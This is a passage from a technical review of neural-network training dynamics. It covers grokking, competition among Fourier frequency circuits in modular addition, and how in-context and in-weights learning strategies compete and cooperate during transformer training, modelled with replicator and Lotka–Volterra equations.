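This is the same growth law as in the two-circuit model, but weight decay has the opposite effect. With 400 examples and 360 nuisance features, $q$ is about 0.1. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and there is no decay, the core feature initially grows at a rate of 0.002. A decay strength of 0.001 cancels that growth, and Gning and Dohmatob's simulations confirmed that the network then fails to grok. When the network does grok, their formula for the grokking time matched the simulations without any fitted constants. If there are more nuisance features than examples, memorization leaves no training error and accuracy on new examples stays at chance.

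Weight decay and incomplete memorization are two of several things that can keep the generalizing circuit growing after memorization. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, the core feature grows in proportion to its size but the nuisance weights don't, so a replicator equation for both competitors would be wrong.

Another explanation attributes grokking to a change in how the network learns. A network can begin in a "lazy" regime, in which its weights move so little that it behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features, and later enter a "rich" regime, in which it learns new features. According to *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023), Kumar and colleagues found a form of grokking without any penalty on complexity and traced it to this transition, and Lyu and colleagues proved under idealized conditions that the transition can cause grokking. This explanation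 is compatible with competition between circuits, because a path through two unequal weights also grows at a steady rate first and in proportion to its size only later. It mainly addresses why the generalizing circuit develops late, which the efficiency account assumes.

Numerical instability could also contribute to grokking. In 2022 Thilak and colleagues described "slingshots", late cycles of instability in networks trained with optimizers like Adam. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, note that slingshots often accompany grokking when there is no explicit regularization. A spike in the loss would temporarily bring back the error that drives selection, which might let a generalizing circuit grow. But most of Varma and colleagues' networks grokked without slingshots, so instability isn't necessary for grokking.

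Grokking also occurs in models that have no circuits, which is the most serious challenge to using it as evidence for competing circuits. Miller and colleagues produced it in linear regression with two training examples, one useful input and three misleading ones. They had to choose the initial weights carefully, with 0.0005 on the useful input and 0.9 on each of the others. Accuracy on new examples then lagged behind training accuracy from about epoch 20 to epoch 1,000. They also found grokking in Gaussian processes, which predict by comparing a new case with known ones, without needing an unusual starting point. In both settings, grokking disappeared when they removed the penalty on complexity.

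Linear regression produces much the same accuracy curve, even though its weights don't grow in proportion to their size and so don't follow a replicator equation. A late jump in accuracy is therefore not evidence for replicator dynamics. Such evidence has to come from measurements inside the network, such as Nanda and colleagues' two losses.

### Predicting when a network will grok

Several papers from 2026 predict when grokking will happen, and most of them use the total weight norm without separating the circuits. The idea goes back to *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022), which found that as the weight norm increases, training loss falls and stays low, while loss on new examples falls and then rises again. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data quickly, but it generalizes only after its norm has shrunk to the range where loss on new examples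 is low. By changing the initial norm, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks.

Truong and colleagues turned this into a formula. If weight decay shrinks the squared norm exponentially, the delay is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\text{squared norm at memorization}}{\text{squared norm after grokking}},$$

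where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In 293 runs, the delay scaled as the formula says with both weight decay and learning rate. A forecast made at the moment of memorization was off by 35% on average. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) did better with a rule that combines the norm with a measured angle. After calibration on a single setting, it predicted the delays in 26 runs with other settings to within 18% on average, although the longest delay was 41 times the shortest. Repeated runs with identical settings differ by about 20%, so there was little room for improvement.

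Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derived the same inverse dependence on learning rate and weight decay for linear models and observed it in modular addition. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found a weaker dependence on weight decay. It fitted a power law to 297 runs after the fact, and the time to generalize was proportional to weight decay raised to the power −0.64. Doubling weight decay would then shorten that time by 36%, compared with 50% under the other formulas.

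These forecasts don't show whether circuits compete, because the delay is also inversely proportional to weight decay in the two-circuit model. However, that model makes the delay depend on how small the generalizing circuit is, rather than on how large the memorizing solution is, as in the norm formula. Halving the generalizing circuit just after memorization would postpone the takeover in the worked example by about 35 time units but would hardly change the total norm.

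Experiments that hold the norm fixed come closest to testing this. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, none of six networks grokked after the experimenters froze either the norm or the weight decay, while all three untouched networks did. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, got a different result by training for longer. They held the norm at values from 15% below to 15% above the level at which networks normally grok, and the networks grokked at every value. Each 10% increase in the norm roughly doubled the time they took to grok. Grokking therefore doesn't require a particular norm, but the norm affects how fast some other process happens.

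That something could be the growth of the generalizing circuit. A memorizing network with larger weights is more confident on its training examples, and the gradient from the cross-entropy loss shrinks exponentially as confidence grows. Truong, Doan and colleagues saw the frequencies of the generalizing circuit strengthen during the same period, but they did not manipulate the circuits, and they describe the link as a correlation.

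Song and Ye came closer to predicting which of the two solutions a network learns first. They measured how long small transformers took to memorize random answers and, separately, how long they took to generalize on modular division. Larger models did both faster, but memorization sped up more. Consistent grokking should therefore begin at the model size where memorization becomes faster than generalization. Across ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes were almost perfectly correlated, although grokking typically began at a size about 32% smaller than predicted.

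They then extrapolated to larger primes, which give larger datasets. Their fitted curves implied that above a prime of about 168 (uncertainty range 149 to 193), no model of any size would grok consistently. When they trained networks on larger primes, they found five exceptions, at 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199. The forecast was right about the trend, but its boundary was somewhat too low. It required only the two learning times, without any information about how one circuit affects the growth of the other.

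## Competition between equally good solutions in modular addition

Memorizing and generalizing circuits differ in efficiency, which helps predict which one takes over. But the generalizing solution to modular addition exists in many equally good versions. Competition between solutions of equal fitness is called neutral, because only their initial sizes and chance can decide it. Modular addition is the closest laboratory case of neutral competition inside a neural network.

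### Adding on a circle

A network can add modulo $p$ by spacing the numbers from 0 to $p-1$ evenly around a circle and adding their angles. On the circle of frequency $k$, the number $t$ is at $kt/p$ of a full turn. With $p=7$ and $k=2$, the order around the circle is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. To add 5 and 4, the network adds 3/7 and 1/7 of a turn. The result, 4/7, is the position of 2, which equals 5 + 4 modulo 7.

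Frequencies $k$ and $p-k$ give mirror images of the same circle, so there are $(p-1)/2$ different circles. If $p$ is prime, they are all equally good. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero factor $m$ preserves the addition table, since $ma+mb=m(a+b)$, but it turns one circle into another. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so reordering the weights of a network that uses one circle gives an otherwise identical network that uses another. Training on a random part of the table breaks this symmetry slightly. If $p$ isn't prime, some circles can't solve the task by themselves. With $p=12$, for example, the circle of frequency 2 puts 0 and 6 at the same point.

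Equally good circles can still work better together than alone. A circle of frequency $k$ gives each answer $c$ a score of $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$, which is highest for the correct sum. With $p=59$ and one circle, the correct answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score 0.994. If we add the scores from circles of frequencies 1 and 8, the correct answer leads by 0.32, more than 50 times its lead with one circle, because answers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on the other.

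He, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this benefit for $p=23$ in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They built networks by hand from 128 neurons and varied the number of frequencies. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.03 with four and practically zero with all 11. So the symmetry between circles means that chance determines which ones a network ends up with, but it doesn't imply that one circle should eliminate all the others.

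### Which circles survive

Ding and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 59, which allows 29 circles. Each number had an embedding, a list of 128 adjustable values. The network joined the embeddings of the two inputs and passed them through two layers of 100 neurons each. Training used 80% of the addition table, the AdamW optimizer (a version of Adam with ordinary weight decay), a learning rate of 0.01 and a strong weight decay of 0.5. Ding and colleagues measured each frequency's signal, its total squared strength in the embeddings, over 30,000 steps.

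All 29 frequencies began with similar signals. The random starting values imply a standard deviation of about 9% of the average. By the end, three to five circles had survived and the rest had decayed to almost nothing. If every circle had grown or shrunk at the same percentage rate, the standard deviation would have stayed at about 9% of the average. So either something amplified the initial differences, or the rest of the network gave some circles a growth advantage.

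To see whether the initial signal mattered, Ding and colleagues generated ten random embeddings and trained with each one 50 times, changing the other starting weights and the choice of training examples. The correlation between a frequency's initial signal and the fraction of runs in which it survived was 0.85. Single runs are much harder to predict than these survival rates, and the frequency with the largest initial signal did not always survive.

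They also changed the initial signals directly. When they made one frequency much stronger than the others, it survived in nearly every run, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely survived. In another experiment, they gave two frequencies substantial signals and set all the others to one millionth. The stronger of the two always survived, and the weaker survived more often the closer its signal was to the stronger one's. These interventions show that a stronger initial signal causes a frequency to survive, which the correlation alone could not show.

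A second predictor was how fast each signal changed during the first four steps. Weight decay shrank all the signals, but those that shrank less were more likely to survive. Ding and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the survivors from the rest, and it was right 83.8% of the time. But if three to five of 29 circles survive, predicting that none will survive is right 83% to 90% of the time. They do not report balancing the two groups, and if they didn't, the classifier may have been no better than that. They also tested whether frequencies whose initial pattern was closer to a perfect circle survived more often, and the results were inconclusive.

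### How many circles survive

More circles survived when Ding and colleagues increased the embedding size from 16 to 128 or increased $p$. They compare embedding size to the resources in an ecosystem, where more resources can support more species. But a larger embedding also makes the initial signals more equal. Their standard deviation is about 25% of the average with an embedding size of 16, compared with 9% for 128, so more circles might survive because none starts much stronger than the others. Equalizing the initial signals in small embeddings would separate the two explanations.

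Without weight decay, all the frequencies survived and the network failed to generalize. The number of surviving frequencies fell gradually as weight decay increased. This is consistent with the idea that weight decay removes circles that the loss doesn't support strongly enough, but it doesn't show that the circles suppress one another.

The surviving circles worked together. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one circle from the embeddings, the network could not do the task. With two circles the loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero. Two circles can be enough, however, if the network is trained with the right pair. When they trained a network whose initial embedding contained only the two strongest circles from a finished run, it reached a loss of about $10^{-7}$, and did so faster than the original network. When they kept two random circles instead, training was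 unstable and at least three circles survived. The circles are equally good on average over random starts, but some suit a particular set of starting weights better than others.

In one experiment, only the strongest frequency had a nonzero initial signal, but the network still ended up with four circles. The replicator equation allows a frequency to grow from zero only with mutation. In Ding and colleagues' network, the later layers still had random weights that could respond to the missing frequencies, so gradients could rebuild those frequencies in the embeddings.

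### Fitting equations to the circles

Ding and colleagues first tried a quadratic model inspired by the Lotka–Volterra equations. With $x_i$ as the signal of circle $i$, $dx_i/dt$ is a weighted sum of all the signals and all products of two signals. The model fitted the measured rates of change almost perfectly. But when they ran it forward from the initial signals, small errors accumulated and the solution soon became unstable.

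They then dropped the products, which left

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,x_j + b_i ,$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the effect of circle $j$ on circle $i$ and $b_i$ is a constant. This linear model reproduced the trajectories well. It still worked after they used lasso regression, a method that sets most coefficients to zero. Some of the remaining coefficients were positive and others negative, so they concluded that some pairs of circles collaborate and others compete.

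The failure of the quadratic model is weaker evidence against Lotka–Volterra than it seems. Ding and colleagues attribute the model's instability to overfitting, and a Lotka–Volterra equation would have had far fewer coefficients to fit. Every term in its expression for circle $i$'s growth contains $x_i$, whereas the quadratic model also includes products that involve only other circles. With 29 circles, the quadratic model has 464 coefficients per circle, while a Lotka–Volterra equation has 30, the same number as the linear model.

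The linear model's success shows that products of signals aren't needed to describe these runs. It also counts against the replicator equation as a necessary description, because in the linear model a circle's growth need not be proportional to its size. But the runs were easy to describe. Ding and colleagues fitted only the first 1,000 steps, because weight decay dominated after that. With their settings, a circle that receives no gradient loses about 1% of its signal at each step, so its signal falls more than 20,000-fold over 1,000 steps. A linear equation fits this exponential decay exactly, and most of the 29 circles were dying.

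The linear model also can't explain why initial signals matter. If a linear equation settles at a single steady state, it reaches that state from any starting point. With the same coefficients, it would therefore predict the same survivors regardless of the initial signals, which contradicts the experiments that changed those signals. The model can match different survivors only if its coefficients change from run to run, in which case the coefficients already specify which circles survive.

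If no frequency is special, by symmetry the average effect of one circle on another can depend only on how their frequencies are related. The linear model would then need 30 coefficients instead of 870. A stricter test would be to estimate those 30 from many runs and use them to forecast new runs. Any further differences between circles in a single run must come from that run's random starting weights or choice of training examples.

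### Three factors inside each neuron

Newer work derives the growth equations from the loss. It begins with individual neurons, each of which contains a mixture of frequencies at the start and ends up with only one. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) analyze a network with one hidden layer and separate weights for the two inputs. For each frequency in a neuron, let $u$ and $v$ be the strengths of the two input weights and $w$ the strength of the output weight. While all the weights are small and the phases (the positions of the waves) are aligned,

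$$\frac{du}{dt}=Cvw-\lambda u,\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=Cuw-\lambda v,\qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=Cuv-\lambda w,$$

where $C$ is a positive constant and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay.

Three factors multiply here because knowing only $a$ leaves every value of $a+b$ modulo $p$ equally likely. The neuron therefore has to multiply the two inputs, and its output weight supplies the third factor. He et al. confirmed that the product matters by replacing the neurons' response function after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with a squared response, which produces products of the inputs, but fell to about 4%, roughly chance, with a linear one.

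If the three strengths are equal, with common value $x$, the equations reduce to $dx/dt=Cx^2-\lambda x$. Without weight decay, the solution is

$$x(t)=\frac{x_0}{1-Cx_0t},$$

which reaches infinity at time $1/(Cx_0)$. The frequency that starts largest gets there first, while all the others are still finite. Suppose a neuron has two frequencies that start at 1 and 0.9, and measure each one's energy by its squared size.

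| Leader's size | Rival's size | Leader's share of the energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 55% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 60% |
| 10 | 4.7 | 82% |
| 100 | 8.3 | 99.3% |

The rival never gets larger than 9. Wang and colleagues prove that, in general, the share of the frequency with the earliest blow-up time approaches 100% as that time arrives. The approximation fails once the weights are large, so the result describes how one frequency comes to dominate but not the final state of training.

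The same equation gives an exact replicator equation for the shares $p_i=x_i/X$, where $X$ is the sum of the sizes:

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=CX\,p_i\Big(p_i-\sum_j p_j^2\Big).$$

Weight decay cancels out of the equation for the frequencies' shares, and each frequency's fitness advantage grows with its own share, so any mixture is unstable and the frequency with the largest share eventually dominates. But the frequencies don't slow one another down, so they only appear to compete, like the modes of a linear network. Erasing the leading frequency from a neuron early in training should therefore not change how the others grow.

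With weight decay, these frequencies have the same kind of size threshold as other three-factor circuits, here $x_0=\lambda/C$. In Wang and colleagues' networks of 2,000 neurons, weight decay shrank most neurons toward zero, and the few that grew had one dominant frequency. With the strongest weight decay they tried, training failed.

### Predicting a neuron's frequency

Size is only one part of a frequency's head start. In He and colleagues' network, both inputs use the same weights. Let $\alpha$ be the input strength of one frequency, $\beta$ its output strength, and $D$ its phase misalignment, the angle by which the output wave deviates from the best match to the input wave. While the weights are small,

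$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D .$$

A frequency grows fastest when $D$ is zero, and it shrinks at first if $D$ is more than a quarter turn. Training also pulls $D$ toward zero, and pulls faster as the strengths grow. He and colleagues prove that if all frequencies start with the same strength, the one with the smallest misalignment dominates the neuron with high probability. Its early advantage comes only from its random starting phase, so a different frequency will have the advantage in another neuron.

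This could explain why the early rate of change helped Ding and colleagues predict survival. A well-aligned circle receives a stronger gradient from the loss, which offsets more of its weight decay. Ding and colleagues did not measure phases across the layers, so they could not test this explanation directly.

He and colleagues illustrate their prediction with one neuron, in which the winning frequency began with a comparatively large strength and a small misalignment. They also varied both quantities and found that the final strength changed as predicted. They do not report how often the rule correctly predicts the winning frequency across all neurons.

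Wang and colleagues do report such a score. They trained a network of 50 neurons on the complete addition table for $p=7$ and ran their simplified equations from the same starting weights. About half of the neurons settled on a dominant frequency, and the equations correctly predicted it for 93% of those. However, only three frequencies are possible when $p=7$, so guessing would be right about a third of the time, and the score leaves out the neurons that did not settle. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the approximation holds throughout training.

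### From one neuron to the whole network

A network can keep all the frequencies even when only one wins in each neuron. In He and colleagues' experiment with $p=23$ and 512 neurons, each neuron specialized in one frequency, but together the neurons covered all 11. If the winning frequency in each neuron is independent of the others and equally likely to be any of the 11, each frequency gets about 47 neurons, and the chance of missing one is negligible. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the winners are spread evenly for modular addition and similar operations, provided that the weights start random and the network trains on the complete table.

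The networks with few surviving circles had a different design:

| Study | Possible circles | Surviving circles | Numbers enter through a shared embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | 56 | 5 | Yes |
| Ding and colleagues | 29 | 3 to 5 | Yes |
| He and colleagues | 11 | 11 | No |

A shared embedding could make circles depend on one another. Once some neurons use a circle, the loss gradient strengthens that circle in the embedding, which makes it more useful to every other neuron. A circle that few neurons use is strengthened less, so weight decay can shrink it. In He and colleagues' network, each neuron has its own input weights, so this feedback is absent. The studies also differ in training data, optimizer settings and modulus, and none changed only the embedding, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

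Neurons also compete with one another, and the number of factors matters here too. He et al. found that with a squared response, a few neurons with well-aligned starting phases grew much faster than the rest and dominated the output. This didn't happen with the more common ReLU response, which passes on positive sums unchanged. A ReLU neuron's output is proportional to its input weights and its output weights, which makes two factors. Squaring counts the input weights twice, which makes three. This fits the general rule that three-factor growth amplifies a head start while two-factor growth preserves it.

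The training method can change how many neurons remain in use without changing the algorithm they carry out. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 and estimated the effective number of neurons from the sizes of their output weights. With ordinary gradients and Adam, about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer remained in use. With gradients rescaled to the same size for every neuron, the number rose to 254 and accuracy on new examples fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

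They explain that a neuron stays in use if its gradient is large enough relative to weight decay, much as a frequency has to exceed a threshold in Wang and colleagues' equations. Almost all of the loss of neurons happened after the network fit the training data and before it generalized. The loss was reversible, because rescaling the gradients after grokking spread the output weights over more neurons again. These results concern neurons, not frequencies, but they show that a forecast of how many competitors survive has to account for the training method.

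Adam raises a problem for the three-factor explanation. Under sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, head starts fade because every weight moves at the same speed. Yet initial signals mattered in Ding and colleagues' networks, which they trained with AdamW. This is probably because each value in an embedding mixes all 29 frequencies. Adam rescales the gradient of the whole value, so it doesn't equalize the growth of individual frequencies.

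Competition between circles stops being neutral when some frequencies are stronger than others in the inputs. In an experiment in *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), the network received each number as a shifted copy of a wave pattern containing three frequencies, with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. It learned the frequencies one at a time, starting with the strongest. The researchers could predict this order from the strengths, which they knew in advance, without relying on small differences between random starting weights.

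### Lottery tickets and head starts

He and his colleagues call their account a lottery ticket mechanism, after a hypothesis that Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin published in 2019. Under this hypothesis, a large network contains small subnetworks, called winning tickets, that can match the full network's accuracy if trained alone from their original starting weights. Researchers normally find a ticket by training the full network and then removing the unimportant parts, so they identify the winner only after training. With modular addition, they know the candidates before training, so they can measure each one's head start and predict which will win.

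Ding and colleagues' experiment with two circles resembles a test for winning tickets. The two strongest circles from a finished run trained well by themselves, while two random circles did not. But training well alone is different from winning against other circles. The lottery ticket hypothesis leaves open whether a ticket wins because its weights are larger, because they are better aligned, or because it suppresses its rivals. Ding and colleagues showed that size matters by changing the initial signals, and He and colleagues' equations include alignment as another factor. Neither result establishes that the winning circles suppress the losing ones.

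Chance also plays a different role here than in neutral competition in biology. In a biological population, random births and deaths keep changing the shares of equally fit types, so the winner remains uncertain for a long time. Gradient descent that uses every example in a fixed training set at each step has no randomness after the start, so two networks with the same starting weights and training set will end up with the same circles. In Ding and colleagues' runs, the survivors varied even when the starting embedding was the same, but they had changed the other starting weights and the training examples each time. A forecast that used the strengths and phases in every layer might therefore do much better than one based on the embeddings alone.

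## In-context learning strategies that both compete and cooperate

Language models can pick up a new task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if a prompt gives two unfamiliar symbols the labels 0 and 1 and then repeats the first symbol, a model needs in-context learning to answer 0. In-weights learning stores knowledge, such as the capital of France, in the weights during training for later use.

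In 2023 researchers reported that in-context learning can appear during training and later fade, a pattern they called transience. It is roughly the reverse of grokking, because the solution that works on new cases comes first and one tied to the training data replaces it. The replacement isn't surprising if the later solution has a lower training loss, but it is harder to explain why the network learns the earlier solution at all.

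### Two ways to label a character

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studied this in transformers with only two attention layers. The data were images of handwritten characters from 12,800 classes, each with 20 images and a fixed label. Every training sequence showed two labeled images followed by an unlabeled query image. One of the labeled images always came from the query's class, so the network could either copy that image's label or learn which label belongs to which class.

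Four tests separated the possible strategies:

| Test | Change from the training sequences | Strategy that succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | The labels 0 and 1 replace the usual ones | Copying the label of the matching image |
| In-weights | The prompt contains neither the query's class nor its label | Recalling the label from the weights alone |
| Constrained | The right label is in the prompt, next to an image of another class | Recognizing which label in the prompt belongs to the query |
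| Flip | The two labels trade places | Copying scores 100%, recall scores 0% |

In-context learning appeared first and initially controlled the output. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, it coexisted with a second strategy that gradually took over. The second strategy was to pick, from the labels in the prompt, the one that training had linked to the query's class. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning, shortened here to constrained recall. It differs from pure recall, which the network did not learn: even after much longer training, it got only 0.08% of the in-weights test right. By the end of training, constrained recall chose the right one of the two labels 98.7% of the time.

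### The part that both strategies use

Both strategies depend on the second layer, where attention heads find a label in the prompt and copy it to the output. They differ in the first layer. For in-context learning, first-layer heads attach information about each image to the label that follows it, so the second layer can select the label whose image matches the query. For constrained recall, the first-layer heads at each label attend to the label itself, and the second layer selects the label that the network learned to associate with the query during training.

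Singh and colleagues tested this by swapping layers between checkpoints. When they gave every checkpoint the second layer from the end of training, in-context learning still rose and fell almost exactly as before, apart from the initial phase in which the second layer forms. When they gave later checkpoints the first layer from an earlier one, the strategy stopped changing, which shows that the takeover happens in the first layer.

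Two strategies can share a part without one helping the other. To test whether one did help, the experimenters trained networks on sequences with labels reshuffled every time, so that only in-context learning could work. If the strategies only competed, in-context learning should have formed sooner without its rival, but the networks got stuck on a long plateau. When the experimenters supplied the second layer from a finished standard run and kept it fixed, in-context learning formed quickly.

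That second layer had once supported in-context learning and might have kept traces of it, so a stricter experiment used second layers from a run on data that only constrained recall could solve. Layers taken from roughly 10 million to 32 million sequences into the run still allowed in-context learning to form. Earlier and later ones did not, presumably because the early ones were unfinished and the late ones too specialized.

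The strategies also compete. Networks that had fully learned constrained recall never developed in-context learning when training switched to the standard data, although networks that had only begun to learn constrained recall developed in-context learning temporarily. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", a term from game theory.

Constrained recall seems to help in-context learning, mainly without being helped in return. When first-layer heads were prevented from attending to the previous position, in-context learning never appeared, but constrained recall developed much as usual. In-context learning also doesn't depend on a favorable initialization, as the survival of a circle in modular addition partly does. Disabling the three first-layer heads that had carried it in the main run delayed it only slightly in a new run from the same initial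 weights.

### The interaction matrix

Singh and colleagues condensed these results into a model with four vectors. Vector $a$ stands for the part that only in-context learning uses, $d$ for the part that only constrained recall uses, and $b$ and $c$ for the shared parts. Gradient descent minimizes

$$L = \big(\lVert a^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\big)\,\lVert d^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2 .$$

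Stars mark the target values, and $\otimes$ forms every product of one entry from each vector, so a strategy works only if all its parts are right. The loss multiplies the two errors, so reducing either one lowers it. The constant $\mu$ is an error that in-context learning cannot remove, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the direct competition between $a$ and $d$. Vector $d$ has 160 entries and the others have 20, which makes constrained recall slower to learn. In simulations, in-context learning formed first and then disappeared, although from some random starts the model never left its initial plateau.

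The interactions are easier to see if every vector already points toward its target, which we can take to have length 1. Only the lengths then matter. Let $a$ and $d$ now be lengths, and let $b$ and $c$ share the length $s$:

$$L = \big[(1-as^2)^2+\mu\big](1-ds^2)^2+\alpha a^2d^2 .$$

Differentiating the gradient flow for this loss gives an interaction matrix like the one in the Lotka–Volterra equations. Early in training, when all the lengths are small, its entries have these signs:

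| Effect on the growth of | More $a$ | More $s$ | More $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ (in-context learning only) | − | + | − |
| $s$ (shared) | + | + | + |
| $d$ (constrained recall only) | − | + | − |

A pure competition model would make all six off-diagonal entries negative, which would be wrong for four of them. It would also be wrong about the strategies as wholes. The strength of in-context learning is $as^2$, and a small increase in $d$ affects its growth rate in two ways. The shared part grows faster, which adds about $4as^2(1+\mu)$, while $a$ grows more slowly. If all three lengths are 0.1 and $\mu=\alpha=0.1$, as in the simulations, the positive effect is about 100 times as large as the negative one. Once constrained recall is complete, with $d=s=1$, both effects are negative.

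Constrained recall therefore helps in-context learning early in training and later displaces it. A Lotka–Volterra model of the two strategies cannot reproduce this change, because each of its interaction coefficients has a fixed sign, positive for help or negative for competition. Adding the part that the two strategies share as a third variable solves the problem.

The matrix is symmetric because all the parts descend the same loss. In-context learning should therefore also help constrained recall at first. This seems to conflict with the experiment, where blocking in-context learning made little difference to constrained recall. Perhaps the early help and the later competition roughly cancel. The model shows a brief setback in constrained recall just as in-context learning forms, and Singh and colleagues found a similar setback when they re-examined the transformer's loss curves.

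### Making in-context learning last

The model also suggested how to prevent the takeover. Suppose in-context learning is complete, with $a=s=1$, and constrained recall is still negligible. Then

$$\frac{dd}{dt} \propto \mu(1-d) - \alpha d .$$

If $\mu$ is positive, constrained recall can grow from nothing. If $\mu$ is zero, it shrinks, and the strategy that formed first keeps control.

In the experiments, in-context learning had to match two different images of the same character, whereas constrained recall matched an image to a label that never changed. Singh and colleagues guessed that the variation between images caused in-context learning's remaining error. When they removed this variation by making the matching image in the prompt identical to the query, in-context learning persisted. The same change worked in 12-layer transformers, where in-context learning showed no sign of declining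 by the end of training. This is weaker evidence, because in-context learning fades so slowly in these larger networks that it had not disappeared completely in the comparison run either.

This is a real prediction because the experimenters used the model to choose the intervention. It covered which strategy would win, but not when. The phenomenon also depends on the architecture and the data. With two attention layers, in-context learning emerged under only one of the three position encodings they tried. With additional processing layers and fewer images per class, it faded and then came back, which the model does not explain.

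### Four algorithms on Markov chains

More than two strategies can interact during training. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, which move among a set of states (here ten) with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each training set used between 4 and 2,048 chains, and each sequence came from a single chain.

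A network can predict the next state in four ways:

| | Counts single states | Counts pairs of successive states |
|---|---|---|
| **Retrieval** | Identifies the training chain from how often each state occurs, then uses its stored probabilities | Identifies the chain from its transitions, then uses its stored probabilities |
| **Inference** | Predicts states in proportion to how often they have occurred | Predicts what has usually followed the current state |

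Retrieval from pairs predicts the training chains best, and inference from pairs predicts new chains best. Park and colleagues shuffled the sequence to tell which algorithm a network was using, since shuffling changes the predictions only if the network uses pairs. They also checked whether its predictions on new chains were biased toward the chains it had trained on.

The resulting phase diagram shows which algorithm dominated for each number of chains and training steps. Networks ended up using retrieval when there were few chains and switched abruptly to inference from pairs when there were many. At intermediate numbers, inference from pairs was transient. With 128 chains, it appeared after about 600 steps, and then the error on new chains began to rise again as retrieval slowly took over.

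The boundary also depended on the network and the data. When the network's internal representation was made four times as wide, inference from pairs required 1,024 chains, 16 times as many as before. Park and colleagues infer that wider networks memorize chains relatively faster. With two states instead of ten, the chains were so easy to memorize that inference from pairs almost never appeared.

They also described each checkpoint as a weighted average of the four algorithms. The weights fitted the networks' predictions almost perfectly on training chains, and the same weights predicted the error on new chains. This tests the weights on different data but does not forecast later checkpoints, because the weights were fitted at the same checkpoint. The fit also cannot reveal cooperation. The weights must add up to one, so when one algorithm gains weight, the combined weight of the others falls,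 whether or not it helps them develop.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, reproduced the four phases in networks of similar size and traced the circuits behind them. Both algorithms that use pairs rely on a first layer that attends to the previous state, but their second layers differ. In Singh and colleagues' networks, the strategies shared a second layer and had different first layers. Circuits for competing strategies can therefore overlap in either layer, although an overlap alone doesn't show that either circuit helps the other form.

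### A weighted average with three fitted parameters

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, replaced the separate weights for every checkpoint with a formula. They considered tasks for which two predictors are enough. The memorizing predictor $M$ assumes that every prompt comes from one of the training tasks, and the generalizing predictor $G$ assumes that it comes from the wider distribution from which those tasks were drawn. They modeled the network's output as

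$$p\,M + (1-p)\,G, \qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K .$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps, $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and $\Delta K$ is a penalty for its greater complexity. To estimate complexity, they compressed the code and data that each predictor needs and measured the size of the result. Three fitted numbers complete the formula: $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ set how fast evidence accumulates, and an exponent inside $\Delta K$ sets how heavily complexity counts. The weight $p$ plays the role of a Bayesian posterior probability, and since Bayesian updating is a form of replication, it also behaves like a share. Differentiating gives

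$$\frac{dp}{dN} = (1-\alpha)\,\gamma\,\Delta L\,N^{-\alpha}\;p\,(1-p).$$

This is the replicator equation for two competitors, with an advantage that shrinks as training goes on. The complexity penalty gives the generalizing predictor a head start.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three numbers to checkpoints from 11 training runs at a time, for 72 combinations of task and network settings, and tested the formula on conditions left out of the fit. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions on linear regression. The mean agreement was 0.92 on classification, and the mean rank correlation was 0.97 on a task of estimating the contents of an urn. Fitting separate weights at every checkpoint instead, as Park and colleagues did, would take over 900 parameters for many of these combinations.

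The formula also implied when memorization should overtake generalization. Setting the log-odds to zero gives

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta K}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the complexity penalty would quadruple the wait. More training tasks raise the penalty and also shrink the memorizing predictor's advantage in loss, so the wait should grow superlinearly with the number of tasks. Experiments on the urn task confirmed this. But the last two takeovers, in the longest runs, departed from the predicted times because the networks moved toward memorization more slowly than the formula implied. The formula predicted the timing of takeovers less reliably far outside the range of most of the runs.

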